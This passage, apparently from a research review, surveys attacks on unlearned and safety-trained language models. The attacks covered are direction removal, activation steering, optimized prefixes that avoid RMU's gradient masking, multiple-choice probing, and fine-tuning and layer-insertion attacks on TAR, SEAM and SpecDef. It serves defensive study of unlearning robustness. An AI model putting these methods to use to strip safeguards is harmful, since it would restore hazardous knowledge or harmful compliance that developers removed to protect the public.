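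This attack requires the original model, which an outsider may not have. Łucki and colleagues also tried directions computed from the unlearned model alone, by comparing its activations on hazardous and ordinary text. With these directions, RMU recovered to between 52.5% and 54.6%, depending on the ordinary text. NPO and DPO recovered about as much as before, with one choice of text working better for each.

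The RMU result also shows that information can be missing from the activations and still be in the weights. When Łucki and colleagues read the answers directly from the RMU model's intermediate activations, they reached only 31.8% at the best layer. Yet the same weights produced the answers once they removed a few directions.

Dang and colleagues repeated the attack in 2026 on models they had trained toward adding or ablating the direction of a general concept. The original Zephyr model answered 63.9% of the biology questions correctly. The attack raised the addition models' accuracy from under 30% to between 62.5% and 63.8%, nearly the original level. The ablation models recovered less, rising from 39.8% to 54.4% with the truthfulness direction, from 38.8% to 50.7% with sentiment, and from 48.3% to 60.6% with refusal.

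The target used to train the ablation models, x − c·d(dᵀx), suggests one reason for the difference. Projecting d out of it gives

(I − d dᵀ)(x − c·d(dᵀx)) = x − d(dᵀx)

for any value of c. If training had reached the target exactly and the attack had used exactly d, the attack would have turned the exaggerated edit into an ordinary projection. The scores after the attack would then show how much hazardous knowledge survives when someone projects out truthfulness or sentiment, which is most of it. This can only be a rough reading, because training merely approximates the target and the attack used a separate direction for each layer. It also tells us little about projecting out a direction for hazardous biology itself.

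The attack's reliability varied between models. Directions computed from cybersecurity text restored biology knowledge almost perfectly in the addition models, so unlearning had apparently shifted activations for both subjects in much the same way. In the sentiment-ablation model, however, the cybersecurity directions lowered biology accuracy from 38.8% to 34.2% and MMLU accuracy from 49.5% to 36.9%.

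### The same attack on detoxified models

*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) tests direction removal on models trained to write less toxic text. The paper's own method, REPO, trains a small classifier to tell toxic from non-toxic tokens by their activations, and trains the language model to make the two sets of activations indistinguishable. Circuit breakers, one of the methods compared, trains a model so that its activations on unwanted text are at right angles to the original ones. The table shows average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, for prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. Before detoxification, GPT-2 medium scored 0.513 and Gemma 2B scored 0.486.

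| Method | GPT-2 medium, before attack | GPT-2 medium, after | Gemma 2B, before attack | Gemma 2B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPO | 0.206 | 0.308 | 0.215 | 0.217 |
| NPO | 0.230 | 0.335 | 0.439 | 0.442 |
| DPO | 0.224 | 0.315 | 0.244 | 0.248 |
| RMU | 0.363 | 0.525 | 0.356 | 0.357 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.332 | 0.335 | 0.412 | 0.415 |

In GPT-2, RMU again lost its entire effect, while REPO, NPO and DPO each lost about a third of theirs. REPO ended with the lowest toxicity, but only 0.007 below DPO, so these results don't show that erasing toxicity from the activations adds much protection against this attack. The effect of circuit breakers barely changed, though they had removed less toxicity to begin with.

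In Gemma, the attack of removing the chosen directions had almost no effect, whichever method had been used. But a short fine-tuning run on toxic text raised the RMU model's toxicity score to 0.579, above that of the original Gemma, so the model could still easily produce toxic text. The failure of this kind of attack is therefore weak evidence that the behavior was erased.

None of these models had gone through a strict weight projection.

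### Steering toward forgotten knowledge

An attacker can also try to steer an unlearned model back to the erased subject. Seyitoğlu, Kuvshinov and colleagues did this without the original model in *Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering* (2024). They replaced the names in each question with unrelated ones and subtracted the model's average activation on these versions from its activation on the real question. The difference should represent the subject, and adding it back should strengthen any remaining associations.

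They tested a Llama 2 chat model that had unlearned Harry Potter, using 62 questions that a base Llama 2 model could easily answer. They sampled 2,000 replies to each question and checked whether the most frequent word was the correct answer. Word frequency identified correct answers with a score of 0.75 without steering and 0.92 with it, where 1 is perfect. The model without unlearning scored 0.98. The unlearned model was thus already leaking answers before steering, and steering made them easier to distinguish from wrong ones.

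Steering did not help with narrower subjects. A small model had learned and then unlearned facts about two invented authors. Across 40 questions about them, steering made correct answers more frequent for almost none and less frequent for some. Seyitoğlu and colleagues also tested steering on GPT-2 XL after ROME, a method for editing single facts, had replaced facts such as a person's native language with false ones. Steering moved the model away from the false answer but did not recover the true one.

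They attribute the difference to the breadth of the subject. Thousands of texts connect Harry Potter with his friends, his school and his adventures, so steering toward the general subject can reactivate many links. The model may have learned an invented author's birthplace from a single sentence. This fits the point that a steering vector can activate stored knowledge but not supply it. However, breadth may be only part of the explanation, because the three tests also used different models and unlearning methods. The facts about the invented authors also came from fine-tuning, so they may have been easier to remove, as in Deeb and Roger's tests.

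### Safety lost through harmless steering

Developers also steer models for ordinary reasons, such as making them more helpful or getting answers in a fixed format. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) found that such steering can weaken refusal even when every example used to compute the steering vector is harmless. They tested three chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights on 400 harmful requests. In this threat model, the developer applies the steering and the attacker can only send prompts.

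Steering Llama 3 8B with a vector for compliance raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 2% to 38.5%, while refusals of harmless requests fell only from 2% to 0%. This loss of safety is not very surprising, because the researchers computed the vector by contrasting refusals with compliant answers. It is more surprising that steering Llama 2 7B toward JSON, a format for structured data, raised the share of harmful requests answered from 0% to 11.5%, along with raising the share of valid JSON outputs from 61% to 74%. Steering also made automated jailbreaks more effective. The success rate of one jailbreak on Llama 2 rose from 77% to 95% with compliance steering and to about 89% with JSON steering.

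Xiong and colleagues explain this with a dot product. Suppose a model refuses when a score wᵀx, computed from its activation x, exceeds a threshold. Adding a steering vector v, scaled by α, to the activation changes the score by α·wᵀv. If a harmful request scores 5, the threshold is 4 and steering contributes −2, the score drops to 3 and the model complies. A vector with a negative component along w can have this effect even if it doesn't represent refusal or harm.

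They also found that steering changed the model's predictions most in the first few tokens of a reply, where a chat model normally begins to refuse or comply. This part of the explanation may not apply to reasoning models. Yamaguchi and colleagues generated several chains of reasoning for each prompt and several answers for each chain. Fixing the chain made the outcome much less variable in all four models, so the decision to refuse often forms during the reasoning. On prompts where the chain determined the outcome, a distilled Llama model often decided in the first sentence of the chain, while GPT-OSS-20B decided more gradually.

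*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) examined vectors for traits such as sycophancy and openness in six models with 3 to 32 billion weights. On plain harmful requests, steering usually changed the share that the models answered by less than 15 percentage points. Combining steering with simple jailbreak templates raised the share by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the trait.

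A vector's overlap with the refusal direction predicted these changes well. In the five models larger than 3 billion weights, under one of the templates, a vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction correlated with its effect on the share of requests answered at between −0.92 and −0.95. Vectors that pointed away from refusal made the models less safe, while those that pointed toward it made them safer but also made them refuse more harmless requests. The smallest model showed no clear relationship.

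To test whether the overlap caused the effect, Li and colleagues projected the refusal direction d out of each steering vector before adding it. In the five larger models, this typically made the average change in the share answered only 15 to 25% smaller. In Qwen 14B under one template, the average change fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points. The overlap therefore contributes to the effect, but despite the strong correlation, most of the effect remains without it.

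Li and colleagues give two possible reasons. Refusal may depend on several directions, so that a vector with no component along d still overlaps with others. Alternatively, later layers may respond to the corrected vector by changing how much they write along d. Holding dᵀx at its unsteered value in every later layer would distinguish the two, because any remaining effect would have to come from other directions.

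Steering for a harmless purpose could also restore behavior that a developer has projected out of the weights. For example, a vector for an informal tone may have a component along a removed toxicity direction d, and by the derivation above, this component would stay in the residual stream up to the last layer. Subtracting the component from the vector beforehand might work better than it did in Li and colleagues' experiments, because no layer of a fully projected model can write along d again. The vector could still overlap with other directions that make the model more toxic.

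## Whether new prompts can reach what was removed

Someone who can only write prompts has the least power over an edited model. A prompt changes the model's input but not its weights, so it can restore a behavior only if some route to that behavior survived the edit. A complete write-side projection blocks one such route for every possible prompt, but it is still unknown how many others remain.

### What a prompt can change

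With the exceptions described earlier, dᵀx stays at zero in every layer of a fully projected model whatever the user types, because no input can make the edited matrices write along d. If a prompt still brings the behavior back, the model must be producing it without d.

A new prompt can restore the behavior because later layers may also depend on directions other than d, the one removed. Suppose a layer triggers the behavior when wᵀx exceeds 4, where x is the layer's input, w = 0.6d + 0.8u, and d and u are perpendicular unit vectors. In the original model, a typical request gives x = 5d + 2u and a score of 0.6·5 + 0.8·2 = 4.6. Projection removes the first term and leaves 1.6, so the behavior stops. A differently worded request that raises the component along u to 6 gives 0.8·6 = 4.8, and the behavior returns even though the edit is still in place.

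After Arditi and colleagues projected refusal out of a Llama 2 chat model, the model's default system prompt restored much of it. The prompt may have reached the removed behavior, but it also asks for safe answers, so the model may have refused because of that instruction rather than its safety training.

Most edits that target harmful content leave more ways for a prompt to reach what was removed. PISCES and SNMF change only some of the MLP neurons, and a prompt that activates the others can still produce the removed direction. EMBER uses English text to find the tokens to edit. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* lists the resulting limitation, which is that the edit would not suppress a subject when a prompt refers to it in another language.

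### Optimized prefixes

Łucki and colleagues used an automated search to find text that, when placed before hazardous questions, makes an unlearned model answer them. The search used only six WMDP questions, which the original model had answered correctly and the unlearned model had not. They then measured accuracy on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions.

The prefix raised the RMU model's accuracy from 29.9% to 53.9%, recovering 70% of the accuracy lost to RMU (the unprotected model scored 64.4%). The NPO model rose from 29.5% to 46.0% (47% of its loss), and the model trained with DPO to refuse rose from 27.9% to 49.0% (58%). Like the ten harmless training examples in the same study, a single prefix can't supply that many answers, so the knowledge must have come from the weights. The prefix worked about as well as removing directions from the activations for NPO and DPO, but clearly less well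 for RMU, where removing directions had restored all the lost accuracy.

Finding the prefix required access to the model's weights, so a customer with only a company's chat window couldn't run the search. But the prefix is ordinary text, so the customer could reuse one that someone else had found on a published or leaked copy of the model. With ordinary prompts and no access to the weights, Doshi and Stickland had recovered at most a moderate amount of knowledge from models unlearned with RMU and LLMU.

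These scores also overstate what a user would get in conversation. Łucki and colleagues counted the option to which the model assigned the highest probability, out of four, as its answer, even if the model would have refused or written nonsense when asked to reply. RMU models normally produce gibberish on hazardous subjects. Some prefixes made the RMU model fluent in conversation again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. The prefixes with the best multiple-choice scores did not always restore this fluency.

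### Why a failed search is weak evidence

Earlier tests had found RMU resistant to this kind of search, and the way RMU works helps explain why. The search tries changes to the text and keeps those that bring the model closer to the desired answer. It can't try every change, so it uses the gradient to estimate how each one would affect the answer.

RMU disturbs that estimate. Dang and colleagues describe its effect as flooding the residual stream with random noise. Suppose the useful part of an activation has length 10 and unlearning adds noise of length 300 at right angles to it. The next layer rescales its input to a fixed length, so a given change in the useful part now alters that input only about a thirtieth as much, since 10/√(10² + 300²) ≈ 0.033. What remains of the gradient is also misleading, because it describes how later layers respond to the noisy activation and not how they would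 respond if the noise were gone. (The lengths are invented.)

In research on adversarial attacks, this problem is called gradient masking. The defense keeps the search from finding attacks that would still work. Łucki and colleagues warn that this can make noise-based unlearning look more robust than it is. They adapted their search to look for text that keeps the model from detecting the hazardous subject, so that it doesn't produce the noise.

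Projection adds no noise. In a fully projected model, the gradient of dᵀx with respect to the prompt is exactly zero, which is accurate because no prompt can change dᵀx. Gradients along all other directions remain usable. A failed search would therefore be somewhat stronger evidence that no working prompt exists for a projected model than for an RMU model, although it would still have covered only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts.

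The evidence on prompt attacks against PISCES comes from a small preliminary test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried one adversarial prompt from earlier work and, for each of five subjects, a suffix optimized on three questions. On average, the attacks changed accuracy by −6 to +0.3 percentage points, relative to the unedited model's score. Because the effect was so small, they left prompt attacks out of their main evaluation.

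RMU and ELM did equally well in this test. But Łucki and colleagues' adapted prefix undid most of RMU's effect, while this test found almost no surviving knowledge after RMU, so it may also have missed knowledge that survived PISCES. The two studies used different models, subjects and question formats, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues used the adapted kind of search on their detoxified models. The table shows average toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. The original GPT-2 medium scored 0.513, and the original Gemma 2B scored 0.486.

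| Method | GPT-2 medium, before | GPT-2 medium, with prefix | Gemma 2B, before | Gemma 2B, with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPO | 0.206 | 0.208 | 0.215 | 0.217 |
| NPO | 0.230 | 0.347 | 0.439 | 0.472 |
| DPO | 0.224 | 0.660 | 0.244 | 0.269 |
| RMU | 0.363 | 0.389 | 0.356 | 0.358 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.332 | 0.393 | 0.412 | 0.428 |

The prompt search barely affected the REPO models, although some of the behavior was still there. Removing directions from the activations had undone about a third of REPO's effect on GPT-2, and fine-tuning that model on ten toxic examples raised its toxicity to 0.294.

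The DPO result for GPT-2 has the opposite problem, because the prefix made the model more toxic than it had been before any detoxification. An optimized prefix can probably push any model toward toxic text, including one that was never detoxified. Measuring how much of the increase reflects a weakness of DPO would require attacking the original model in the same way.

### Recognizing an answer without producing it

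A user can also change the form of the question, which takes no search. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* tested the same questions in open-ended form and as multiple choice with four options. The table shows percent accuracy on eight erased subjects. Guessing gives 25% on multiple choice and close to zero on open-ended questions.

| Edit | Gemma 2 2B, open | Gemma 2 2B, multiple choice | Llama 3.1 8B, open | Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice |
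|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 74.2 | 74.5 | 86.2 |
| PISCES | 6.5 | 60.5 | 5.3 | 51.5 |
| PISCES and EMBER | 5.8 | 37.0 | 8.5 | 33.5 |
| SNMF | 18.2 | 45.2 | 10.0 | 38.2 |
| SNMF and EMBER | 10.0 | 37.5 | 4.8 | 30.0 |
| CRISP | 2.5 | 28.7 | 5.5 | 38.3 |
| CRISP and EMBER | 12.0 | 27.5 | 9.7 | 28.2 |
| RMU | 8.2 | 43.2 | 4.8 | 25.2 |
| RMU and EMBER | 12.0 | 25.2 | 9.0 | 21.2 |

The difference between open and multiple-choice questions is largest for PISCES. Gemma kept about a tenth of its original accuracy on open questions, but 72% of its above-guessing accuracy on multiple choice (35.5 of 49.2 points). Llama kept 7% and 43%. The difference was smaller with SNMF, the edit closest to strict projection. Gemma kept 29% on open questions and 41% on multiple choice, and Llama kept 13% and 22%.

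Accuracy above chance may not all come from surviving knowledge of the subject, because a model can sometimes rule out an implausible option without knowing the right answer. This can't explain the differences between methods, though, because all of them were tested on the same answer options.

Adding EMBER lowered multiple-choice accuracy in every case, by 23.5 points for PISCES on Gemma but only about one point for CRISP. Accuracy on open questions often rose slightly, though. The researchers tuned the settings separately for each combination, so the embedding edit may have allowed gentler changes to the MLPs. That would also explain why open-question accuracy on neighboring subjects rose from 36.2% to 59.8% when EMBER was added to RMU on Gemma.

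The choice of test also affects the edit itself. The table uses the settings that did best on multiple choice. When the researchers instead chose settings by open questions, the Llama model edited with PISCES answered only 11.0% of those questions correctly but got 76.0% right on multiple choice, not far below the unedited model's 86.2%. SNMF on Llama showed the same pattern, with 10.0% and 65.3%. A developer who tested only with open questions could release either model believing that the subject was gone. RMU was the exception, with nearly the same multiple-choice accuracy with either choice of settings.

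The form of the question also matters for models that answer questions about images. In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) took a Qwen model with 3 billion weights that could recognize ten celebrities and used several methods, all based on further training, to make it unlearn three of them. After RAZOR, which changes only the part of the model that processes images, the model named the three people in 6% of their photos. But when the question gave the name and asked whether this was the person shown, the model said yes for 93% of the photos. After Mmunlearner, which updates selected weights, it named them in 0% of the photos and said yes for 41%. A model that tends to say yes to everything would also score high on the yes-or-no questions, so 93% and 41% are upper limits on what the model still recognized.

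### Reviving knowledge and supplying it

A prompt can also contain information about the removed subject. If it states the answer, the model can simply copy it, so a correct response is not evidence of what the edit left in the weights. Results are harder to interpret when the prompt gives context that is related to the answer but doesn't state it. Such context may reactivate a stored association, or it may narrow the possibilities enough for a good guess.

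Lin and colleagues tested this by adding a description of the person, such as their profession, without naming them or giving enough detail to identify them for certain. The table shows the percentage of photos for which the model gave the right name.

| Method | Forgotten people, no context | Forgotten people, context | Other people, no context | Other people, context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 77.3 | 89.7 | 81.1 | 95.0 |
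| RMU | 46.0 | 79.3 | 40.6 | 79.9 |
| SLUG | 4.3 | 32.7 | 21.3 | 57.9 |
| RAZOR | 6.0 | 15.0 | 40.3 | 65.6 |
| Mmunlearner | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.9 | 96.7 |
| HFRU | 0.3 | 0.3 | 99.1 | 99.9 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that context can partly reactivate forgotten knowledge. Their results for RMU and SLUG support this, since context added 33 points for RMU and 28 for SLUG but only 12 for the unedited model. The 9-point gain for RAZOR is weaker evidence because it is smaller than the unedited model's gain, although the unedited model had less room to improve.

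However, context helped the RMU, SLUG and RAZOR models even more with the seven people they were supposed to remember. Unlearning had made the models worse at naming faces in general, and the descriptions partly compensated for this. The researchers suspect that the descriptions also fit some of the other celebrities, who had similar professions or public roles. With only three forgotten people, one helpful description could also raise the average a lot.

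The unedited model is an imperfect control because it knows the faces. To tell whether a prompt revives knowledge or supplies it, researchers would need to compare the edited model with one that never learned the faces, as for relearning attacks. If a description leaves ten plausible names, such a model could guess correctly one time in ten.

Knowledge supplied in the prompt can still be dangerous, even when the model's use of it isn't a failure of the edit. A model that has lost a hazardous subject may keep the general chemistry and reasoning needed to work with a technical document that a user pastes in. Projecting out a direction for the subject might interfere with this, because dᵀx also stays at zero while the model reads the document. But the model can still use what it reads if it can represent the document's content along other directions.

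## Training models to resist harmful fine-tuning

A weight projection doesn't constrain later training, so refusal could return in Glass and colleagues' models while the edit stayed almost intact. Other researchers have tried to prepare a model for such training by choosing weights from which harmful fine-tuning makes little progress or damages the model. They want to increase tamper resistance, the degree to which a safeguard survives changes to the weights or activations. Another approach keeps hazardous material out of the training data from the start. The main experiments with all these methods protect refusal training or remove knowledge by means other than strict projection.

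### Rehearsing the attack

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) developed Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which simulates attacks on the model during training. They assume an attacker who has the weights and can fine-tune them for perhaps 500 steps, but has only a small fraction of the compute used to train the original model.

TAR starts from an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't have to be robust. For hazardous knowledge, the researchers used a method related to RMU, but a weight projection could in principle replace it. TAR then repeats the following loop 750 times.

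1. Copy the current weights θ and run simulated attacks on the copies, each 64 steps of fine-tuning.
2. Measure how much of the safeguard each attacked copy has lost.
3. Change the original weights θ so that the safeguard will survive the next attacks better.
4. In the same update, keep the model's predictions and activations on ordinary text close to what they were.

Written as a formula, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimize

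λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

where E is the average over simulated attacks, L_TR measures harm after an attack, L_retain measures damage on ordinary text, and the two λs set the balance.

Computing the exact gradient of the first term would require tracing the effect of every weight through all 64 steps. TAR instead treats the change made by the attack as fixed, computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones. For example, if the attack moves a weight from 1 to 1.5 and the gradient of L_TR at 1.5 is 2, a defender using a step size of 0.1 moves the original weight from 1 to 0.8. This is an approximation because an attack starting from 0.8 may not move the weight by the same amount.

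When L_TR rewarded the model for predicting hazardous text badly after the attack, the model learned to make the attacker's error rise sharply in the first few steps, but the attack then recovered. Tamirisa and colleagues had more success rewarding high entropy, which means spreading the predicted probability evenly over many possible next tokens. The model trained this way eventually thwarted the simulated attacker at every step.

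The table shows Llama 3 8B's percent accuracy on WMDP before fine-tuning attacks and its average accuracy afterward, taken across 24 to 26 attacks. Guessing gives 25%.

| Subject | No defense | RMU, before | RMU, after | TAR, before | TAR, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 31.2 | 64.9 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 27.5 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 | 42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

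On average, the attacks undid most of RMU's effect but little of TAR's. Some attacks on TAR still succeeded, especially those that used LoRA or learning rates unlike the ones simulated in TAR's training. TAR also lowered accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects by an average of 10.6 points, compared with about one point for RMU.

A version of TAR for refusal did less well. After fine-tuning attacks, the model answered 63.9% of harmful test requests, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. It also scored lower for conversation quality, at 6.3 out of 10 compared with 8.1.

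### Making harmful training backfire

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, proposed SEAM, which lets an attacker train on harmful data but makes the training ruin the model. Let g_a be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and g_b the gradient on harmless ones. A small attack step changes the weights by −ηg_a, which changes the loss on harmless examples by approximately

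−η(g_a · g_b) = −η‖g_a‖‖g_b‖ cos φ

where φ is the angle between the gradients. If they point the same way, the attacker's step also improves the model's ordinary work. If they point in opposite directions, cos φ is −1, and every step toward harmful answers makes the ordinary work worse. SEAM trains the model toward this second case by minimizing

L = L_ul + αL_up + βL_sd, with L_sd = cos φ

The term L_ul makes harmful answers less likely from the start, so an attacker needs more fine-tuning to restore them, which damages the model more. L_up trains the model to refuse harmful requests, which also keeps it usable. The model performed close to chance before any attack when L_up was removed, and its general ability survived the attacks when L_sd was removed.

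Minimizing the cosine of two gradients requires knowing how the gradients themselves change, which involves second derivatives. For a model with 7 billion weights, the full table of these would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. SEAM avoids computing it by comparing gradients at two nearby points. If H is the table and v the direction of interest, then

Hv ≈ [g(θ + εv) − g(θ)] / ε

The error in this estimate shrinks with ε, but a very small ε makes the subtraction numerically unstable.

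On Llama 2 7B, SEAM barely changed general ability, and the protected model could still learn harmless tasks. To test whether the protection carried over to new categories of harm, the researchers trained SEAM on seven of 14 categories and attacked the model with data from the other seven. The table shows harmfulness scores from a classifier and average accuracy on four general benchmarks, both in percent, for attacks of increasing strength.

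| Attack | Undefended, harmfulness | Undefended, ability | SEAM, harmfulness | SEAM, ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 51.6 | 3.8 | 50.9 |
| Weakest | 27.1 | 51.9 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| Second | 78.5 | 50.2 | 1.5 | 47.7 |
| Third | 79.2 | 49.1 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Fourth | 79.6 | 48.8 | 0.0 | 33.7 |
| Strongest | 77.5 | 48.9 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

The strong attacks destroyed the model, as SEAM intends. The weakest attack in the table is more troubling for SEAM because it left the model with 11.7% harmfulness and 49.7% ability. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its ability stays above 30%, a standard that no attack met in their main comparison.

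The trap works fully only if the two gradients are exactly opposite. Take g_a = (3, 4) and g_b = (3, −4), whose dot product is −7. A step against g_a alone harms the ordinary work, but a step against their sum, (6, 0), improves both tasks because the sum has a dot product of 18 with each gradient. The gradients also change as the weights move, so gradients that are opposite in the released model may not still be opposite after a hundred steps.

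When 20% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful and the rest harmless, the undefended model's harmfulness rose to 76.6% and SEAM's to 9.5%. SEAM kept its general ability (50.8%), so it resisted the attack without self-destructing, though it ended just below the researchers' threshold. The researchers report that SEAM also withstood some attacks adapted to it, but leave open whether an attacker could pursue a specific harmful task while preserving the model's other abilities.

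Neither TAR nor SEAM trains against projection. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that projecting out the refusal direction made models trained with either method answer harmful requests more often.

### Slowing the attacker down

A defender could also try to make fine-tuning so slow that an attacker gives up. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues developed such a method in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), but also proved that an informed attacker can undo it.

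The speed of training depends on curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Where the loss curves sharply, large steps overshoot, so training must take small ones. A developer can increase the curvature without changing what the model does. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and outputs their product ab. The product is now 1, and training should raise it to 2 by minimizing ½(ab − 2)². The gradient is (ab − 2)b for a and (ab − 2)a for b.

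- With a = b = 1, both gradients are −1. A step of size 0.1 raises both weights to 1.1 and the product to 1.21.
- With a = 100 and b = 0.01, the product is still 1, but the gradients are −0.01 and −100. The same step gives a = 100.001 and b = 10.01, so the product jumps to about 1,001.

A much smaller step would fix the problem in this toy model. But in a large network, other weights need larger steps, and steps below a certain size have no useful effect.

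SpecDef applies a similar change to whole matrices. A matrix's singular values measure how much it stretches its input along different directions. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a few layers by a factor such as 10,000 and inserts extra layers that cancel the added stretching. Benchmark scores changed by at most one point. When the researchers applied a factor of 10,000 to a Llama 3.1 8B model that had unlearned hazardous biology, every fine-tuning run broke the model before it relearned the material. They count this as a success for the defense. But SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which is a main reason for releasing weights.

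Three theorems explain the method and its limits. The first gives a lower bound on the largest curvature, and this bound rises with the largest singular value of a weight matrix. The bound also depends on how well the network's matrices align, so it can be weak for a badly chosen layer.

The second theorem shows that any method that can raise the curvature arbitrarily high without changing the model's outputs must do so by changing the weight matrices. The proof assumes a feed-forward network, inputs of limited size, and activation functions that amplify differences in their input little, if at all, and whose derivatives obey similar limits. Rosati and colleagues extend the result to common architectures under further technical assumptions.

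The third theorem bounds how many layers an attacker needs to add to undo the defense. If a model has n layers and the largest singular value in any of them is M, an attacker can reduce that value, and with it the defender's advantage, to M^(1/k) by inserting at most (k − 1)n linear layers. For example, an attacker can split a stretch of 1,000,000 among three layers that each stretch by 100. For a given k, the bound on added layers grows in proportion to the number of layers in the model.

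Rosati and colleagues tested this on a model with 360 million weights after altering every layer. Undoing factors of 100,000, 1 million and 10 million required about 4, 6 and 10 times as many weights. With the largest factor, a training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. They conclude that slowing convergence can help prevent users from accidentally removing safeguards but can't provide security against a capable attacker.

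The theorem covers only defenses that work by slowing the optimizer, and it assumes that the attacker knows enough to respond. It doesn't obviously apply to SEAM, which is meant to damage the model under attack rather than slow the optimizer. The theorem also doesn't show that an attacker can use little compute to teach a model something it never learned.

### Claimed and confirmed resistance

The TAR paper originally claimed that the method could withstand 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested this claim and a similar one for RepNoise, which trains a model to turn its activations on harmful questions into noise. The RepNoise paper had reported that its model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

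Almost all of the attacks Qi and colleagues used were of the kinds that the two defenses were supposed to withstand. The original RepNoise test had always presented the training examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues used the same published model, code and settings but shuffled the examples and repeated each attack five times. Changing the random seed could be enough to make either defense fail. The result could also change with a different implementation of the same training procedure, slightly different settings, or a different prompt format in the final test. In a later version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps instead of thousands.

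Rosati and colleagues retested TAR by counting the fine-tuning steps until accuracy on WMDP biology questions passed 60%. At the lowest of five learning rates, accuracy did not pass 60% within the 510 steps tested. At the other four, it did so after 66 to 126 steps on average, compared with 10 to 30 for an undefended model. TAR therefore made these attacks roughly three to seven times as long, which is still a small obstacle.

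*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap across the field. Developers of defenses often report resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to at most around several hundred steps. Part of this gap may come from the units, since each step usually processes several examples. With 32 examples per step, 10,000 examples take 313 steps. But TAR's original figure was in steps, so units can't explain the whole difference.

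The number of fine-tuning steps is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that nobody knows how hard it would be for an attacker to obtain suitable data. Qi and colleagues suggest that developers limit their claims, as makers of safes do. One common rating certifies only that a safe withstands an expert using a specified set of common tools for 15 minutes.

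### What changes when the tester searches for attacks

TamperBench makes the search for a successful attack part of the test. Hossain and colleagues compared 21 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, including five versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that other researchers had trained to be more robust. They used nine attacks:

- two kinds of fine-tuning on harmless data (full-parameter and LoRA)
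- three kinds of fine-tuning on harmful data (full-parameter, LoRA and multilingual)
- three kinds of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with jailbreak-style prompts
- one attack that perturbs the model's embeddings while it runs and leaves the weights alone

The researchers ran 40 trials with different settings for each pair of model and attack, or 7,560 in all. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answers were. They also measured general ability on part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. For each pair, they reported the highest harmfulness score among trials in which the model kept at least 90% of its original MMLU-Pro score.

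Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74. Among undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights, worst-case scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most harmful attack on 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning came close, averaging 0.82 with full-parameter training and 0.81 with LoRA. The embedding attack, which intervenes only while the model runs, was comparatively mild on models with 7 or 8 billion weights. This fits the earlier finding that a failed intervention on activations is weak evidence that fine-tuning will fail too.

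Safety training after pretraining had no consistent effect on tamper resistance. After tampering, Qwen3 models with this training generally had lower harmfulness scores than their base versions, while Llama 3 models had higher ones, apparently because they gave better answers once they complied. Larger size didn't improve resistance in a smaller test with 30 trials per attack. After harmful LoRA training, Llama 3 70B scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B model.

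TAR reduced the worst-case score by 0.12, the clearest improvement among the five robust versions. But before any attack, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. About 0.08 of this drop came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. The harmfulness score is higher for specific and convincing answers, so TAR may have lowered it simply by making the model less capable.

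Searching over attack settings matters because an attacker needs only one success. If 5% of possible settings defeat a defense, a tester who tries one at random will find the defense intact 95% of the time. With 40 independent tries, the chance of finding at least one successful setting is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. A defense that only makes successful attacks less common can therefore look strong when tested against a fixed set of attacks.

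The cap on lost ability usually favors the defense. When Hossain and colleagues maximized harmfulness without the cap, full fine-tuning reduced Qwen3 8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. Such a model complies with harmful requests but may be too damaged to be useful. The cap also gives proper credit to a method like SEAM, which aims to force the attacker to choose between a model that refuses and one that is broken. However, ability loss is measured from each model's state just before the attack, so the cap doesn't penalize a defense for damage it has already caused. TAR's loss of ability therefore has to be reported separately.

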